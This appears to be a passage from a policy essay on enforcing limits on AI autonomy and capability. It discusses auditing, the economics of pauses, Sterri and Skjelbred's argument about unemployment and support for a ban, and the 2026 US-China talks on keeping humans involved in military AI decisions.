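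Autonomy is harder to measure in a laboratory than in a workplace. A developer may not know how long its model could work unaided, but a company's accounts show whether software can make payments or sign contracts without a person's approval. Auditors already check who may authorise a payment, and they could check software the same way. They could also measure how long approvals take. An officer who approves 3,000 decisions in an eight-hour day spends less than ten seconds on each and is probably not reading them.

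These checks work for banks, hospitals and ministries, which keep records and have a lot to lose, but they work badly for a small firm that rents an agent from abroad, and hardly at all for a person at home. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and no regulator can recall it. If inspectors catch one cheat in 20, a fine has to exceed 20 times the gain from cheating to deter a firm that cares only about money.

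Other limits depend on things that inspectors can't measure reliably. A regulator has no good test for whether a system can make discoveries. A cap on the accuracy of advice would require regulators to know the right answers, and users could get round it by consulting several systems with independent errors. The most enforceable rules therefore cover large data centres and the use of AI in large organisations. These rules could preserve many people's jobs and authority, but the underlying capability would still exist.

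None of these penalties works against a government that decides to cheat. States can watch one another's largest data centres, but a state can secretly use its own AI agents to run its tax office or police. It would keep to a limit only if it expected to lose more from everyone breaking the limit than it could gain by breaking it first.

### Whether job losses would build support for a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that workers who lose their jobs to AI might supply the political support a limit needs. The paper is about preventing human extinction and treats agency only indirectly. They respond to a proposal by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to use AI accidents as warnings that could unite people behind a ban on advanced AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a serious accident may never come, or may come too late, and that companies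 can dismiss a small one as a fault they have fixed. Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away, and unions already know how to organise people across borders.

Sterri and Skjelbred think a campaign for a ban would need the job losses to be sudden. If firms replace people slowly, governments can offer small concessions, some workers will find other jobs, and the rest may blame themselves for not retraining. They therefore suggest that campaigners who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

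Sterri and Skjelbred call this strategy ethically dubious but consider it better than exploiting accidents, because most people accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They acknowledge that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, raise tensions between countries and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. The campaign would have to stay secret, since workers would hardly trust allies who had helped put them out of work.

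Payroll evidence so far doesn't show the mass unemployment that a movement for limits might wait for. Firms have mostly kept their experienced staff and hired fewer young people, and graduates who can't find a job have no workplace to organise. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about how people lose influence, a movement that waited for mass unemployment might have less power even if it gained members.

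The ban Sterri and Skjelbred propose would stop research at the frontier, but it would also do little for the people who had won it. A bookkeeper who had lost her job to existing software would still be out of work, because the software would remain legal. Unions would have more reason to demand that people do certain kinds of work than to demand this ban, and they could do so before anyone lost a job. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a ban on deployment alone would have weak support and would let investors keep developing stronger systems until the ban collapsed. That is a real danger, and it suggests that a lasting limit on use would also need some control over development.

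### Pauses and limits in 2026

Much of the political debate in 2026 was about the pace of AI development. The July letter "Pacing the Frontier" addressed it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, returned to the subject in a September essay. AI companies also paused some of their own work. Neither these pauses nor the White House accord on AI, which is voluntary, is a lasting limit on capability, because a company can end its pause or leave the accord when it likes.

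A pause in development also leaves existing systems in use. Suppose AI can already do 30% of a country's office work, but firms have automated only 10%. They could still triple the amount they automate during a year without new models. The pause would give legislators and safety researchers time, which might be very valuable, but it wouldn't protect clerks' jobs unless legislators used that time to pass a law.

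A permanent limit would also cost more than a short pause. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 2% a year under a limit while its rival grows by 5%. After one year the rival would be about 3% larger, a gap most governments could tolerate for the sake of safety. It would be a third larger after ten years and almost two and a half times as large after 30. A government that could easily keep a one-year pause might be unable to keep a permanent limit, especially if the rival spent part of its extra income on weapons.

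Agreement between the United States and China would matter most. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither measure restricts what a company may build, but countries would need shared tests and a way to report violations to enforce a limit, so the talks could make a later limit easier to enforce.

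Bessent announced a more definite agreement after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him as saying the two leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

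If both governments keep to it, this is a real limit on autonomy in an area where a mistake could be catastrophic. It would do much less to preserve the restraint on rulers that comes from soldiers who might refuse an order. If one general approves an attack by 10,000 drones, that satisfies a rule that people must be involved, but the ruler needs only that general's loyalty. The two countries could also dispute what counts as "major", and neither can easily see how much autonomy the other gives its weapons.

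Wider limits look unlikely for now. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told other Pacific leaders the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over chip exports also remain unresolved. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.
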